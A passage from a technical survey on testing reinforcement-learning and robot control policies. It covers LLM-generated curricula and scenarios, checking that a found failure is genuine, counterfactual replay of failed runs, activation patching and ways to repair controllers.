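| Model sees neither the parent nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Agents trained with DiCode made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline. They defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%. No baseline agent defeated either. When parents were chosen at random, both rates fell below 1%, although the average return dropped by only two points.

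The strongest baseline was ordinary training. Prioritized level replay and selection by learnability did no better, probably because they could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain. DiCode could also change equipment, monsters and rules. Its advantage therefore comes partly from a larger set of possible worlds, and a random mutator with the same freedom might have achieved some of it. The last row shows that a language model with this freedom gives no gain without feedback. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) builds a Craftax curriculum without a language model, and a comparison with such a method would help to show how much of DiCode's advantage comes from the language model. The budget of 2 billion steps excludes the language model's computation.

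All these figures measure training gains. DiCode's worlds often make the game easier, which helps the agent learn but makes the worlds poor tests of a finished policy. Mitsides and colleagues also warn that selecting worlds by learnability can favour those decided by luck, where the success rate stays near one half however long the agent trains.

### RoboACE: practice tasks for a robot arm

*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's neural networks unchanged and revises the software around them, which includes prompts, skill descriptions and memory. A language model, GPT-6.1, directs a simulated robot arm by calling either small skills written as code or π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model. A second set of software of the same kind chooses the practice tasks.

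RoboACE alternates between revising the robot's practice tasks and revising its software. In the first phase, the software stays fixed while an agent reads a summary of what the robot can and can't do, then keeps, replaces or adds tasks. An optimiser also improves the agent's procedure for choosing tasks. In the second phase, another optimiser examines the robot's failures, tests changes to its software on the same fixed tasks, and either adopts a change or keeps the old version. The agent then receives a new summary.

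New scenes must load, remain physically stable and have the important objects within the arm's reach. A separate judge checks that the instruction matches the scene. These checks don't prove that a task is solvable, so a policy may still fail because the task is impossible.

In one round, earlier results suggested that the robot's drawer skills did not combine reliably with other actions. The agent kept 27 tasks and added three: closing a top drawer, putting a pudding in place and then closing the drawer, and opening a bottom drawer. In the revision that followed, the robot was instructed to distinguish the drawer's handle from a reference point on its front, and to check that it had the right drawer before moving. Successes rose from 48 to 50 out of 54, which could easily be chance.

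Zhao and colleagues used tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, during development. They then tested the final version on 200 reserved LIBERO conditions and 200 conditions from each of three harder variants.

| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 96.9% | 92.0% | 60.5% | 11.5% |
| Best of six other systems | 98.5% | 90.0% | 60.5% | 12.5% |
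| RoboACE before revision | 63.5% | 64.5% | 59.0% | 19.5% |
| RoboACE after revision | 99.0% | 94.5% | 74.0% | 30.5% |

The gain of 35.5 points on LIBERO is less impressive than it looks, because the initial software made the robot much worse than π0.5 alone. Most of the improvement there removed damage that the added software had caused. The gains on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-X are better evidence, since the final version also clearly beats π0.5 there. (The 96.9% can't be a share of 200 runs, and presumably comes from one of the published reports that Zhao and colleagues included.)

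These results don't show whether changing the practice tasks helped, because Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with a version that revised the robot's software on a fixed set of tasks. They ran one development campaign and measured success rates, but didn't count the new kinds of failure that the practice tasks exposed.

### Opponents and levels for evolved policies

Jorgensen, Nadizar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Search through Genetic Programming and LLM-assisted Curriculum Learning*, used language models to supply the training scenarios and genetic programming to evolve the policies. People designed the schedules. The baseline policies trained only on the hardest scenarios, and no policy trained on scenarios made by people, so the experiments can't show whether language models write better curricula than people do.

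Three language models wrote code for opponents in the board game Connect-4 that were meant to be easy, medium and difficult, but the labels were unreliable. The "easy" opponent from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, played as well as its "difficult" one. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote an "easy" opponent that beat a random player almost every time, so learners had no easy opponent to start against. GPT-4's opponents increased in difficulty most clearly. All three models are now several generations old.

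A short warm-up worked best, with the first 10% of the evolution against an easy opponent and the rest against the difficult one. Longer warm-ups left too little time for the difficult opponent. But against a standard game-playing algorithm that looks three moves ahead, policies evolved with and without the warm-up each won three games out of ten.

A language model trained on Super Mario Bros levels wrote new ones from requests such as "many blocks, many enemies, many pipes". Its developers report that about 88% of its levels are playable. Jorgensen and colleagues ran an A* player on each level and generated a replacement if the player could not finish.

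They tested the evolved policies on 15 levels from the original game, which people had designed. The table gives the average rank of each schedule, where 1 is best, for two ways of encoding the policies. (The ranks add up to slightly less than the printed totals in most rows, so these averages use the individual ranks.)

| Schedule | Linear programs | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rising difficulty, three levels at once | 1.7 | 2.4 |
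| Rising difficulty, swapping one of the three at a time | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Hardest only, three levels at once | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Rising difficulty, one level at a time | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Hardest only, one level at a time | 4.1 | 4.4 |

Practising on several levels at once mattered at least as much as raising the difficulty over time. With one level at a time, evolution favoured policies that suited the current level, and these did worse when the level changed. On new generated levels of the highest difficulty, schedules that raised the difficulty showed no significant advantage over training on three of the hardest levels at once from the start. Each schedule had only ten runs per encoding, because one run took about a day on a 48-core machine. Jorgensen and colleagues used ranks and completion rates to measure how well the policies learned, and did not use the generated levels to look for unknown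 failures in a finished policy.

### Counting types of collision

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted failures in *LeGEND*, which used GPT-4 to turn 20 US accident reports into scenario templates for testing Baidu Apollo. The model first extracts the vehicles' actions in order, then converts them into a formal scenario. The vehicle that did least to cause the accident becomes the tested car, and a genetic algorithm searches for positions, speeds and timings that make it crash.

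The model was less reliable with numbers than with events. For two cars in the same lane, it could propose ranges of starting positions that let the cars overlap, so Tang and colleagues replaced invalid ranges with standard ones. They compared the method with random testing and *AV-Fuzzer*, using 1,400 simulations for each.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 64 | 2 |
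| *AV-Fuzzer* | 297 | 4 |
| *LeGEND* | 96 | 11 |

*AV-Fuzzer* found three times as many collisions as *LeGEND*, but *LeGEND* found almost three times as many types of collision, including all four that *AV-Fuzzer* found. Tang and colleagues define a type by what the vehicles did before the crash, so a single flaw in the driving software may cause two different types.

The comparison also favours *LeGEND* because *AV-Fuzzer* had to use a fixed road and a fixed number of vehicles, while the accident reports covered several roads and different numbers of vehicles. Much of the variety may come from the reports. If engineers wrote templates for the same 20 accidents by hand and ran the same genetic algorithm on them, they might find just as many types, in which case the language model would only have saved them hours of work.

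## Checking that a found failure is the policy's fault

A search keeps whatever raises its score, even if the score rose because of an error in the test. Suppose the grid-world simulator has a bug that counts some harmless bumps into a wall as falls, and that one random layout in 10,000 triggers it. A tester who runs 1,000 random layouts has a 90% chance of missing the bug. A search will probably find the bug before the fatal dead end, which is ten times rarer, and will then breed hundreds of layouts that trigger the bug.

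Such errors also occur in the testing software. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* describes one in the original code for a cooperative navigation task. The program stored references to its starting states instead of copies, so each stored state changed during the run and ended up as the final state. The search then started new tests from states in which the agents had already failed or finished. The original finding that modelling unfamiliar states uncovers more failures no longer held on this task after the researchers fixed all the bugs.

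The scoring rule can also make a search less effective at finding failures. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary against TransFuser, a learned driving system. The adversary controlled several things, including the car in front. Its reward rose as the gap between the cars shrank, with a million extra points for a collision. On a route with a left turn, it learned to close the gap but caused fewer collisions than random actions did.

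### Rerunning the failure

The easiest check is to rerun the scenario with new random seeds. This is necessary even when the software has no bugs, because a search selects runs that went badly, and some of those were unlucky. If a policy falls into a pit in 1% of runs whatever the layout, 1,000 layouts run once each produce about ten failures, and those ten layouts are no more dangerous than the rest. The tester should leave the original failure out of the new estimate of the failure rate. If twenty reruns produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy fails in this scenario less than about 14% of the time.

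Rerunning with the same seed should reproduce the run exactly, but in many simulators it does not. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios in two driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, were flaky, meaning their results varied between identical runs. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured two kinds of flakiness, which affected up to 68% and 74% of tests in some set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5%. These figures come from different simulators and definitions of flakiness, so a tester has to measure it for each set-up.

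*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) identifies collisions and heavy load on the computer as major causes of variation in CARLA. Both are common in a search for failures, which looks for collisions and often runs many simulations at once.

Variation can also come from the policy. The robot model GR00T N1.7 turns random noise into movements, so it may act differently each time it faces the same scene. If it drops an object in three runs out of ten for this reason, the policy is at fault. To separate the two causes, a tester can replay the recorded actions in the simulator. If the robot's path still changes, the simulator causes at least some of the variation.

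A failure that occurs on only some runs may become easier to reproduce once the tester shortens the scenario. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) remove parts of a test, run the remainder several times, and accept the cut only if the same kind of failure still occurs with similar statistics. They tried this on an elevator system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts had removed stretches that added random variation without contributing to the failure.

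### A controller that should pass

If the failure persists, the tester runs a trusted reference controller in the same scenario. A pass shows that the scenario is solvable and that the scoring rule accepts at least one good solution.

*Diagnosing autonomous vehicle driving criteria with an adversarial evolutionary algorithm* (Coletti, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used a reference controller to find faults in scoring criteria. Its evolutionary tester, Gremlin, normally searches for scenarios in which a learned driver does badly. The researchers instead ran it on a "perfect driver", a robot in a virtual town, and scored the robot by the criteria they had written for the learned driver. The criteria handled turns poorly. For example, a rule that penalised every large change of direction would give a low score to a faultless turn at a junction. The researchers used Gremlin repeatedly to improve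 the criteria before applying them to learned drivers.

If the testers had started with a learned driver, they would have mistaken its low scores for a weakness at turns, and retraining might have taught it to turn badly. But the method relies on the reference driver being as good as the testers believe. If that driver actually turns badly, they will loosen the criteria so that its bad turns pass.

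The reference controller should also have the same information as the tested policy. In the grid world, a route planner that reads the whole map can prove that a route exists, but not that the agent could find it with its limited view.

Mazouni and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Eniser and colleagues in 2022, for confirming a bug without a reference controller. The tester makes a scenario easier, for instance by turning a pit into open floor. If the policy solved the original but fails the easier version, it has a bug, because the route it took before is still open. The method catches only failures in scenarios close to ones the policy can solve.

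### Impossible or merely hard

If the reference controller fails as well, the scenario may be impossible. A simple formula can sometimes confirm this, although none exists for a walking robot. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second needs v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its maximum deceleration. On ice, where a is 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. If the obstacle is 60 metres away and there is no room to swerve, no policy can avoid the crash.

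*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* addresses tasks in which a policy must avoid unsafe states. If the environment has no randomness, one safe run proves that a scenario is feasible, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is weak. Failures are therefore unreliable examples of impossible scenarios, and an ordinary classifier trained on them would wrongly label many hard scenarios as impossible.

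The method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), trains its classifier on a mixture of two sources. A share α of the examples consists of scenarios in which the policy has stayed safe at some point in training, all labelled feasible. The rest come from the current policy's runs, labelled by their outcome. For a scenario θ, the ideal classifier outputs

q(θ) = [α d(θ) + (1 − α) s(θ) ρ(θ)] / [α d(θ) + (1 − α) ρ(θ)]

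where d(θ) is how often θ appears in the first source, ρ(θ) how often it appears in the second, and s(θ) the current policy's chance of staying safe.

For an impossible scenario, d and s are both zero, so q is zero and the classifier never labels it feasible. If an earlier version of the policy solved a scenario that the current one always fails, q is 0.5 when α is one half and the scenario is equally common in both sources. A classifier trained only on current runs would output zero for that scenario. But q is also zero for a hard scenario that the policy has never solved, so the classifier can't distinguish it from an impossible one.

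FGE deals with this by continuing to train the policy on scenarios that the classifier does not label feasible. In one task, a hopping robot must avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could stay safe on flat ground, FGE used a third of its training for the gap, and the robot eventually learned to recover there. FGE also trains on scenarios already shown to be feasible where it predicts the current policy will fail. A tester can be sure that a failure in one of these is the policy's fault, because an earlier version of the policy stayed safe there.

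On the difficult scenarios, FGE covered over 50% more than the best of eight other training methods. In all but one of the main environments, when only one method could solve a scenario, that method was almost always FGE. A tester who relied on the other eight would have wrongly concluded that the scenarios only FGE solved were impossible.

The evaluation counts a scenario as feasible only if at least one method stayed safe in it, so feasible scenarios in which every method failed do not lower any score. A single safe run also doesn't prove that a scenario is feasible when the environment is random, because a policy may survive a nearly hopeless scenario by luck.

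### Scenarios that could not happen

A solvable scenario may still be physically implausible, particularly if the search builds it from recorded data. Mazouni and colleagues note that STARLA's developers had difficulty keeping spliced episodes consistent. STARLA can join two states in which the agent expects similar returns even if the simulator could never move from one to the other, and it may keep evolving such episodes for many generations before the final replay shows that they are invalid. A spliced or mutated episode may also contain states that STARLA's grouping of states cannot represent because they are unlike any in the training data.

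Testing tools that change the environment during a run have a similar problem. Mazouni and colleagues describe two for driving that need hand-written rules to keep the adversary realistic, such as a limit on how fast the weather can change. In one, letting the adversary act at very short intervals sometimes led to chaotic traffic. Fixing the whole scenario before the run avoids such sudden changes, but the tool can then no longer react to the policy.

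### A second simulator

A failure may be physically plausible and still depend on one simulator's graphics or physics. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

The MultiSim method runs every candidate road in more than one simulator during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays from the lane's centre by similarly large amounts in every simulator. A failure counted as valid if it did not depend on a particular simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results, reached 65%.

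More than half of the failures from a single simulator were therefore invalid by this standard. Some may still be real, because the simulator in which the car fails could be the most realistic one. Simulators can also share an error that produces the same false failure in each of them.

Hardware tests avoid these problems but are slow and can destroy the machine, so testers usually keep them for a few failures that have passed the other checks. Testers can't skip hardware altogether. *SensoDat* (2024), a collection of sensor data from simulated driving tests, cites evidence that drones behave differently in simulation and in the real world.

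### Counting each failure once

The remaining failures may still all expose the same weakness. On two of the three routes, the adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random actions did, but in every collision that Giamattei and colleagues examined, the car in front had stopped partly in TransFuser's lane and TransFuser had not avoided it. The adversary usually crashed the front car into a roadside obstacle so that its tail stuck out.

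A tester can group failures by what happened in the run, as a diversity archive does, for example by what the policy did in the last few seconds. The tester can then run the slower checks on one failure from each group.

Grouping failures can also show what a search misses. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* plots the failures each method found. In two of seven use cases, random testing found widely different failures, while the guided searches concentrated on clusters that random testing seldom reached. The plots reduce up to 406 dimensions to two, so the distances in them are only approximate.

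### When guided search barely beats random testing

Lin and colleagues found that random testing can beat reward-guided searches, and other comparisons have also produced small or misleading advantages. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted seven faults in a simple simulated car. Their guided method divided possible maps into 216 types based on distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, and ran a map only if its type was new. They gave random testing the same computing time.

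The guided method covered about 80% of the types, compared with 36% for random testing. Both methods found all seven faults. Each map revealed 5.05 faults on average with guidance and 4.50 without it.

Even this small lead is doubtful. The researchers counted a fault as found if its code ran and the car had any accident, but the car had accidents in about a third of runs with no planted faults. If the code for all seven faults ran every time and had no effect, the average map would still appear to reveal 2.3 of them. The guided maps also had longer routes, which gave the car more time to have unrelated accidents.

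Giamattei and colleagues repeated an experiment in which MORLOT, a tester based on reinforcement learning, had clearly beaten random testing. They found that MORLOT detected collisions with the simulator's collision sensors, while the random tester relied on calculated distances and missed many crashes. The table gives the number of violations in four hours, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, same detection | Random, original detection |
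|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When both methods use the same detection, their results are statistically indistinguishable. MORLOT stores what it learns in a table with one row for each exact state. Because the state includes continuous quantities such as speed and position, MORLOT rarely encountered the same state twice and could seldom use what it had learned. The adversary that doubled the number of collisions on two routes instead used a neural network, which can generalise between similar states.

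Guided search did better in the replication of MDPFuzz. With 5,000 tests per method, the guided searches found more failures than random testing in six of seven use cases. They tied with random testing on Lunar Lander, where the policy was the most reliable and failed from only about 0.5% of starting conditions. The researchers mapped these failures with 4 million tests and found that they were clustered, so a search could in principle have used the clustering to find more of them. Uesato and colleagues' predictor did far better than random testing on a much more reliable policy, which suggests that the quality of the guidance matters more than how rare the failures are.

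A fair comparison of search methods needs the same rule for detecting failures and the same simulation budget, including any runs used to train a predictor. Testers should also report computing time, because in most of the MDPFuzz use cases, modelling unfamiliar states took longer than running the tests. They need to repeat each search with different random seeds, since one lucky run can reverse the ranking.

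Finally, they should count the distinct failures that remain after the checks. At the validity rates that Sorokin and colleagues measured, 70 failures from MultiSim would include 49 valid ones, more than the 47 among 100 failures from a single simulator.

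## Counterfactual traces: finding what caused a failure

A counterfactual replay repeats a failed run with one thing changed. The tester keeps the starting state, the policy and every random event from the original run, makes the change, and runs the simulation again. If x stands for everything the tester can set, u for the random events and F for the simulator, the tester compares

F(x, u), which failed, with F(x′, u)

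where x′ differs from x in one respect. If the failure disappears, it would not have happened without the thing that changed. Testers call the recorded replay a counterfactual trace, and Howard lists such traces among the intended outputs of his test harness.

### Keeping the noise fixed

Suppose the agent in the grid world has a 2% chance of slipping on each step, and on step 12 of a failed run it slips into a pit. A tester suspects a nearby wall, removes it and reruns the layout with fresh random numbers. The agent has a 98% chance of not slipping on step 12, so it probably reaches the goal, and the tester wrongly blames the wall. If the tester reuses the original random numbers, the agent slips again and falls into the pit, which shows that the wall made no difference.

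Reusing the seed may not keep the noise the same, as in the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS. If the tester removes a cart that used one random number per step, the agent gets different numbers from then on. The simulator can prevent this by storing the noise separately for each source and step.

The tester also has to decide whether the noise belongs to a place in the environment or to the agent. If a puddle caused the slip, the agent would have stayed upright on another route, but if a worn wheel caused it, the agent would have slipped at step 12 on any route.

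Fixed noise also makes comparisons more precise. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a method for comparing the actions a robot arm could have taken in the same situation. If the outcomes of two actions under shared noise have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated difference shrinks to 1 − ρ times its value under independent noise. If ρ is 0.9, a tester needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

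Separate averages also don't show how often a change does harm. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. Switching from one to the other might never change the result, or it might always reverse it. The average difference is zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires runs that share their noise.

### When the noise is missing

The randomness in some systems cannot be reproduced. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies language-model agents that handle refunds and stock in a simulated online shop. The shop is deterministic, but the agent may respond differently each time. Canale and Soulis restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

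The placebo matters even though the 62 test cases were failures that the agents tended to repeat. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and replayed the original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a tester would credit those successes to the correction being tested. Corrections from Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models at proposing them, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. In one case, a correction from another model led to no successes in five attempts, while the original action led to three.

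If the system's randomness could be repeated but nobody recorded it, the tester can try to infer it. Yang and colleagues' method uses the objects' motion to estimate the noise and hidden properties such as mass and friction, then holds these estimates fixed and changes only the action. Errors in the estimates can make the answer wrong, and several explanations may fit the same recording equally well, as with the puddle and the wheel.

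A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers that all these explanations allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas for this range. In the simplest case, the two actions never lead to the same state. If the observed outcome had probability p and the other action succeeds with probability q, the chance that the other action would have succeeded in this run lies between

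max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) and min(1, q/p)

Suppose moving right ends in a pit half the time and moving up is safe 60% of the time. If the agent moves right and falls, the chance that moving up would have saved it is between 20% and 100%. More data about how often each move succeeds cannot narrow this range.

Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming a particular causal model, Gumbel-max. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) tested how much this assumption can reduce performance. They chose changes to 100 recorded runs of Frozen Lake and calculated the average return under the least favourable compatible model. Changes chosen with their ranges averaged 34.6, compared with −4.8 for changes chosen with the Gumbel-max assumption and the 34.7 possible with exact knowledge of the probabilities.

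### Which feature of the world mattered

A tester can find out which obstacles caused a crash by adding or removing them until the result changes. The tester can add obstacles to an empty track to find the smallest group that reproduces the crash, called a sufficient set, or remove them from the full track to find the smallest group whose removal prevents it, called a necessary set. The 1993 searches for small sets of faults had a similar aim.

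In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a car with a neural controller hits obstacle 6.

| Change to the track | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Keep only obstacles 1, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Remove obstacle 3 | Same crash |
| Remove obstacles 1 and 3 | The original crash does not happen |

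Obstacles 1 and 3 can each contribute to the crash in the same way, so removing one still leaves the other to cause it. A tester who removed only obstacle 3 would therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but only because the car would have nothing to hit there.

In the grid world, removing any one of the five fatal squares saves the agent, so the replays give no reason to blame the pit more than any of the walls. They also don't identify the policy's flaw, which is its habit of taking the first opening after a dead end. The tester has to work that out by comparing what the agent does in the different replays.

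The tester also needs a rule for what counts as the same failure. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) show a case in which removing one obstacle makes the car hit another. They count this as a different failure because they identify each crash by the obstacle involved. Removing a necessary set may therefore just replace one crash with another, so an engineer who wants a safe run has to check that the car reaches the end of the track. The analysis also leaves out obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed, since these can't have influenced the crash.

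In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, Elimelech and colleagues found that a median of two to three obstacles was enough to reproduce the crash. With 15 obstacles, testing every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A guided search reduced this to 399 and found equally small sets. It first uses 200 runs to remove random groups of obstacles, then scores each obstacle as one divided by the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal prevented the crash. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and 1/2 if another must be removed with it. The search then tries high-scoring obstacles first. With only 100 runs for scoring, the ranking was so poor that the search took 1,261 runs in total, more than testing every combination.

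Yaacov and colleagues used the same idea to find necessary sets on tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. The guided search needed 5% to 78% fewer runs than an exhaustive one, depending on the type of track. They then looked for small changes that would prevent the crash, moving only the obstacles in a necessary set. In the simpler of two simulators, both this method and moving obstacles at random always found a change that worked within 400 runs, but this method's changes were smaller. On one track with 19 obstacles, their average distance from the original scene was 0.34, compared with 1.43 for random changes and 0.62 for DeCaF, a method that learns from earlier passes and failures.

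### Generating a scene in which the controller succeeds

A tester can also train a network to propose changes to a camera image. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) did this in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* for a PR2 robot, whose arm moves from one object to the next until it reaches a red cube. A safety rule stops the arm if the next object is too far away. The network receives an image of a scene in which the arm gets stuck and learns to change it slightly, so that the scene still looks realistic and the controller succeeds.

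The network added two objects in one scene and, in another, a green cube in the gap before the red one. Smith and Ramamoorthy placed a real cube in that gap and ran the controller again, and the arm reached its target. Testing in the real scene matters because the generated images also contained small errors around the other objects, any of which might have influenced the result.

The PR2's controller used conventional image processing rather than a learned policy. The network could not learn from it directly, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a second network to imitate it. They also already knew the gap was a cause, so this is a good test of the method, but it doesn't show the method finding a new cause.

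Their other experiments used three learned controllers for a simulated robot that patrols an oil platform. One was trained with cones and barriers, one with cones only and one without obstacles. Smith and Ramamoorthy generated altered scenes to steer each controller towards a goal. The controller trained with both cones and barriers needed the smallest changes and came closest to the goal, and the one trained without obstacles did worst. All three were about equally sensitive to random image noise, so a test with noise alone would have missed this difference.

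### The last chance to avoid failure

The last chance is the latest step at which some sequence of actions still avoids the failure under the same noise. To find it, the tester works backwards from the failure, restoring each earlier state and trying other actions from there. For the agent in the dead end, the last chance is step 10, when it could have gone left instead of up into the pit. It could also have avoided the dead end by going up on step 3.

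The last chance to prevent a failure may come well before anything looks wrong. The car on ice that needs 100 metres to stop can't avoid the obstacle by braking 60 metres away. At 20 metres per second, its last chance to brake in time was two seconds earlier.

After changing an action, the tester must decide what controls the rest of the run. If the original policy takes over again, it may repeat its mistake and make an avoidable failure look unavoidable. Replaying the recorded actions is no better, because the policy chose them for a different situation. To find the last point at which the failure could have been avoided, the tester has to search over later actions too, or use a reference controller that can handle the situation.

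*ACTER* (2024) goes back a set number of steps from a failure, such as a car crash, and searches for another sequence of actions that avoids it. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) limits how many actions may differ from the recorded ones, to keep the result close to what happened. Counting changes is less useful for a steering angle, which can change by any amount, so *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) minimises the distance between the new and recorded actions.

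The smallest change depends on what the tester wants to achieve. In a grid world that Lally and colleagues used, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action to turn the agent back towards the start avoided the fire in most possible versions of the run, but the agent never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the best plan instead replaced the action that had led into the fire, and the agent reached the goal in over 60% of versions.

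An earlier correction sometimes works better than the latest possible one. In the study by Canale and Soulis, one model's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it could choose the step, but by only 28.1 points when it had to correct the last one. Different corrections can also work in the same run. In one refund task, rewriting an email on step 43 raised successes from one in five to five in five, and looking up an order on step 34 raised them from none to three. Five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any correction that the 13 models proposed. Some of these may have had joint causes, so that correcting a single action could not have prevented the failure.

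### Howard's "phobia" trace

In Howard's example, the changed component is the agent's memory, meaning the penalty it puts on squares where it had bad experiences such as eating poison. In one logged decision, the agent chose a 12-move route over a 10-move route to the same food.

| | Chosen route | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 12 | 10 |
| Cost without memory | 12.000 | 10.000 |
| Added cost from memory | 8.153 | Not logged |
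| Total cost with memory | 20.153 | Not logged |
| Sum of bad memories along the route | 5.037 | 5.824 |

The logged totals are 20.153 for the chosen route and 10.000 for the shorter one, but they aren't comparable because only the first includes the memory term. Without that term, the totals are 12 and 10, so the planner would take the shorter route. An engineer can conclude that the memory term caused the detour, which added two moves.

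The log does not show how much memory added to the cost of the shorter route. If the added cost were proportional to the sum of bad memories, the shorter route's total would be about 19.43, which is less than 20.153, so the planner should have chosen it. Either the actual rule is different or the log leaves something out. Logging both routes with memory switched on would settle this.

Removing memory also doesn't show that the detour was a mistake. The agent may have been right to avoid those squares, although Howard calls the behaviour a phobia. The log compares two plans but contains no run in which the agent took the shorter route, so we can't tell what would have happened there. Nor can we tell which memory caused the detour, because all of them were switched off together. To find out, an engineer could erase them one square at a time, or gradually reduce their weight until the planner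 changes its route. If a single old memory was responsible, the engineer would still have to check whether the danger was real and whether the agent had exaggerated it.

### Which part of the network was responsible

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. In activation patching, an engineer copies some of them from a successful run into a failed one and checks whether the behaviour changes. Howard proposes doing this with a closely matched successful run to find the layer responsible for a failure, but reports no results.

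In the grid world, the successful run could use the same layout with a wall in place of the pit, so that the agent leaves the dead end and keeps going left. The engineer copies the activations from just before the agent's tenth move into the run on the original layout. If the agent there now also goes left, the copied activations affect the decision. But they may only carry the information that the square above is a wall. The engineer would then have found where the network represents that square, which may not be where the network goes wrong.

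Howard's version of the test, which replaces a whole layer, can't locate the fault in a network where each layer receives input only from the one before it. Copying any complete layer from the successful run reproduces that run's action, so every layer looks responsible. The engineer has to copy smaller parts, or use a network in which information can take several paths.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this with robot models that have separate parts for interpreting images and instructions and for generating movements. It replaces the information that selected blocks of the movement part receive and leaves the rest unchanged. It then runs the original and altered versions with the same action noise and measures the shift in the robot's predicted path. This shows which blocks use the information, but a shifted path does not by itself mean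 that the robot would complete its task.

Patching can also put the network into a state it could never reach by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that copied activations may not fit the rest of the run. It also warns that a network may have several circuits that do the same job, so patching only one may have no effect, like removing only obstacle 3 from the track. The work recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and checking whether disabling the suspected part destroys the behaviour.

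Changes to the world can also create impossible states. If a tester removes a wall halfway through a run, a policy with memory still has the wall stored, a combination that could never arise in a world where walls are permanent. The tester can avoid this by removing the wall before the start and replaying the whole run, so that the policy builds up its memory in the altered world. But the agent may then take a different route from the beginning and never reach the situation the tester wanted to examine.

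## Repairing the controller and testing the repair

Once engineers know why a policy failed, they can retrain the whole network or change its behaviour only where it went wrong. The table lists five kinds of repair, from those that change the most of the controller to those that change the least.

| Repair | What changes | What it needs from the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on corrections | Any of the weights | The states along the run, and a better action for each |
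| Retraining with protected starting states | Any of the weights, as long as working cases still work | The starting state, and a graded score for the run |
| Retraining through a predictive model | Any of the weights, with a penalty for leaving the old behaviour | The states, and a model of how actions lead to the failure |
| Patches | The action in a few small regions of states | The states that led to the failure, and the exact options in each |
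| Rule layer | Nothing inside the policy | A measurable sign that the failure is coming |

### Retraining on counterexamples

A counterexample is a run in which the controller fails. Engineers can fine-tune a finished controller on such runs, as Zhong and colleagues did with the violations that AutoFuzz found, but a failed run doesn't show what the controller should have done instead. *LEAF* (2026) describes an attempt to learn from failures without that information. The researchers labelled recorded robot runs as successes or failures, fine-tuned two models on both kinds, and then prompted the models to produce successful runs. The models learned little from the failures, for which the label indicated only that the run had ended badly.

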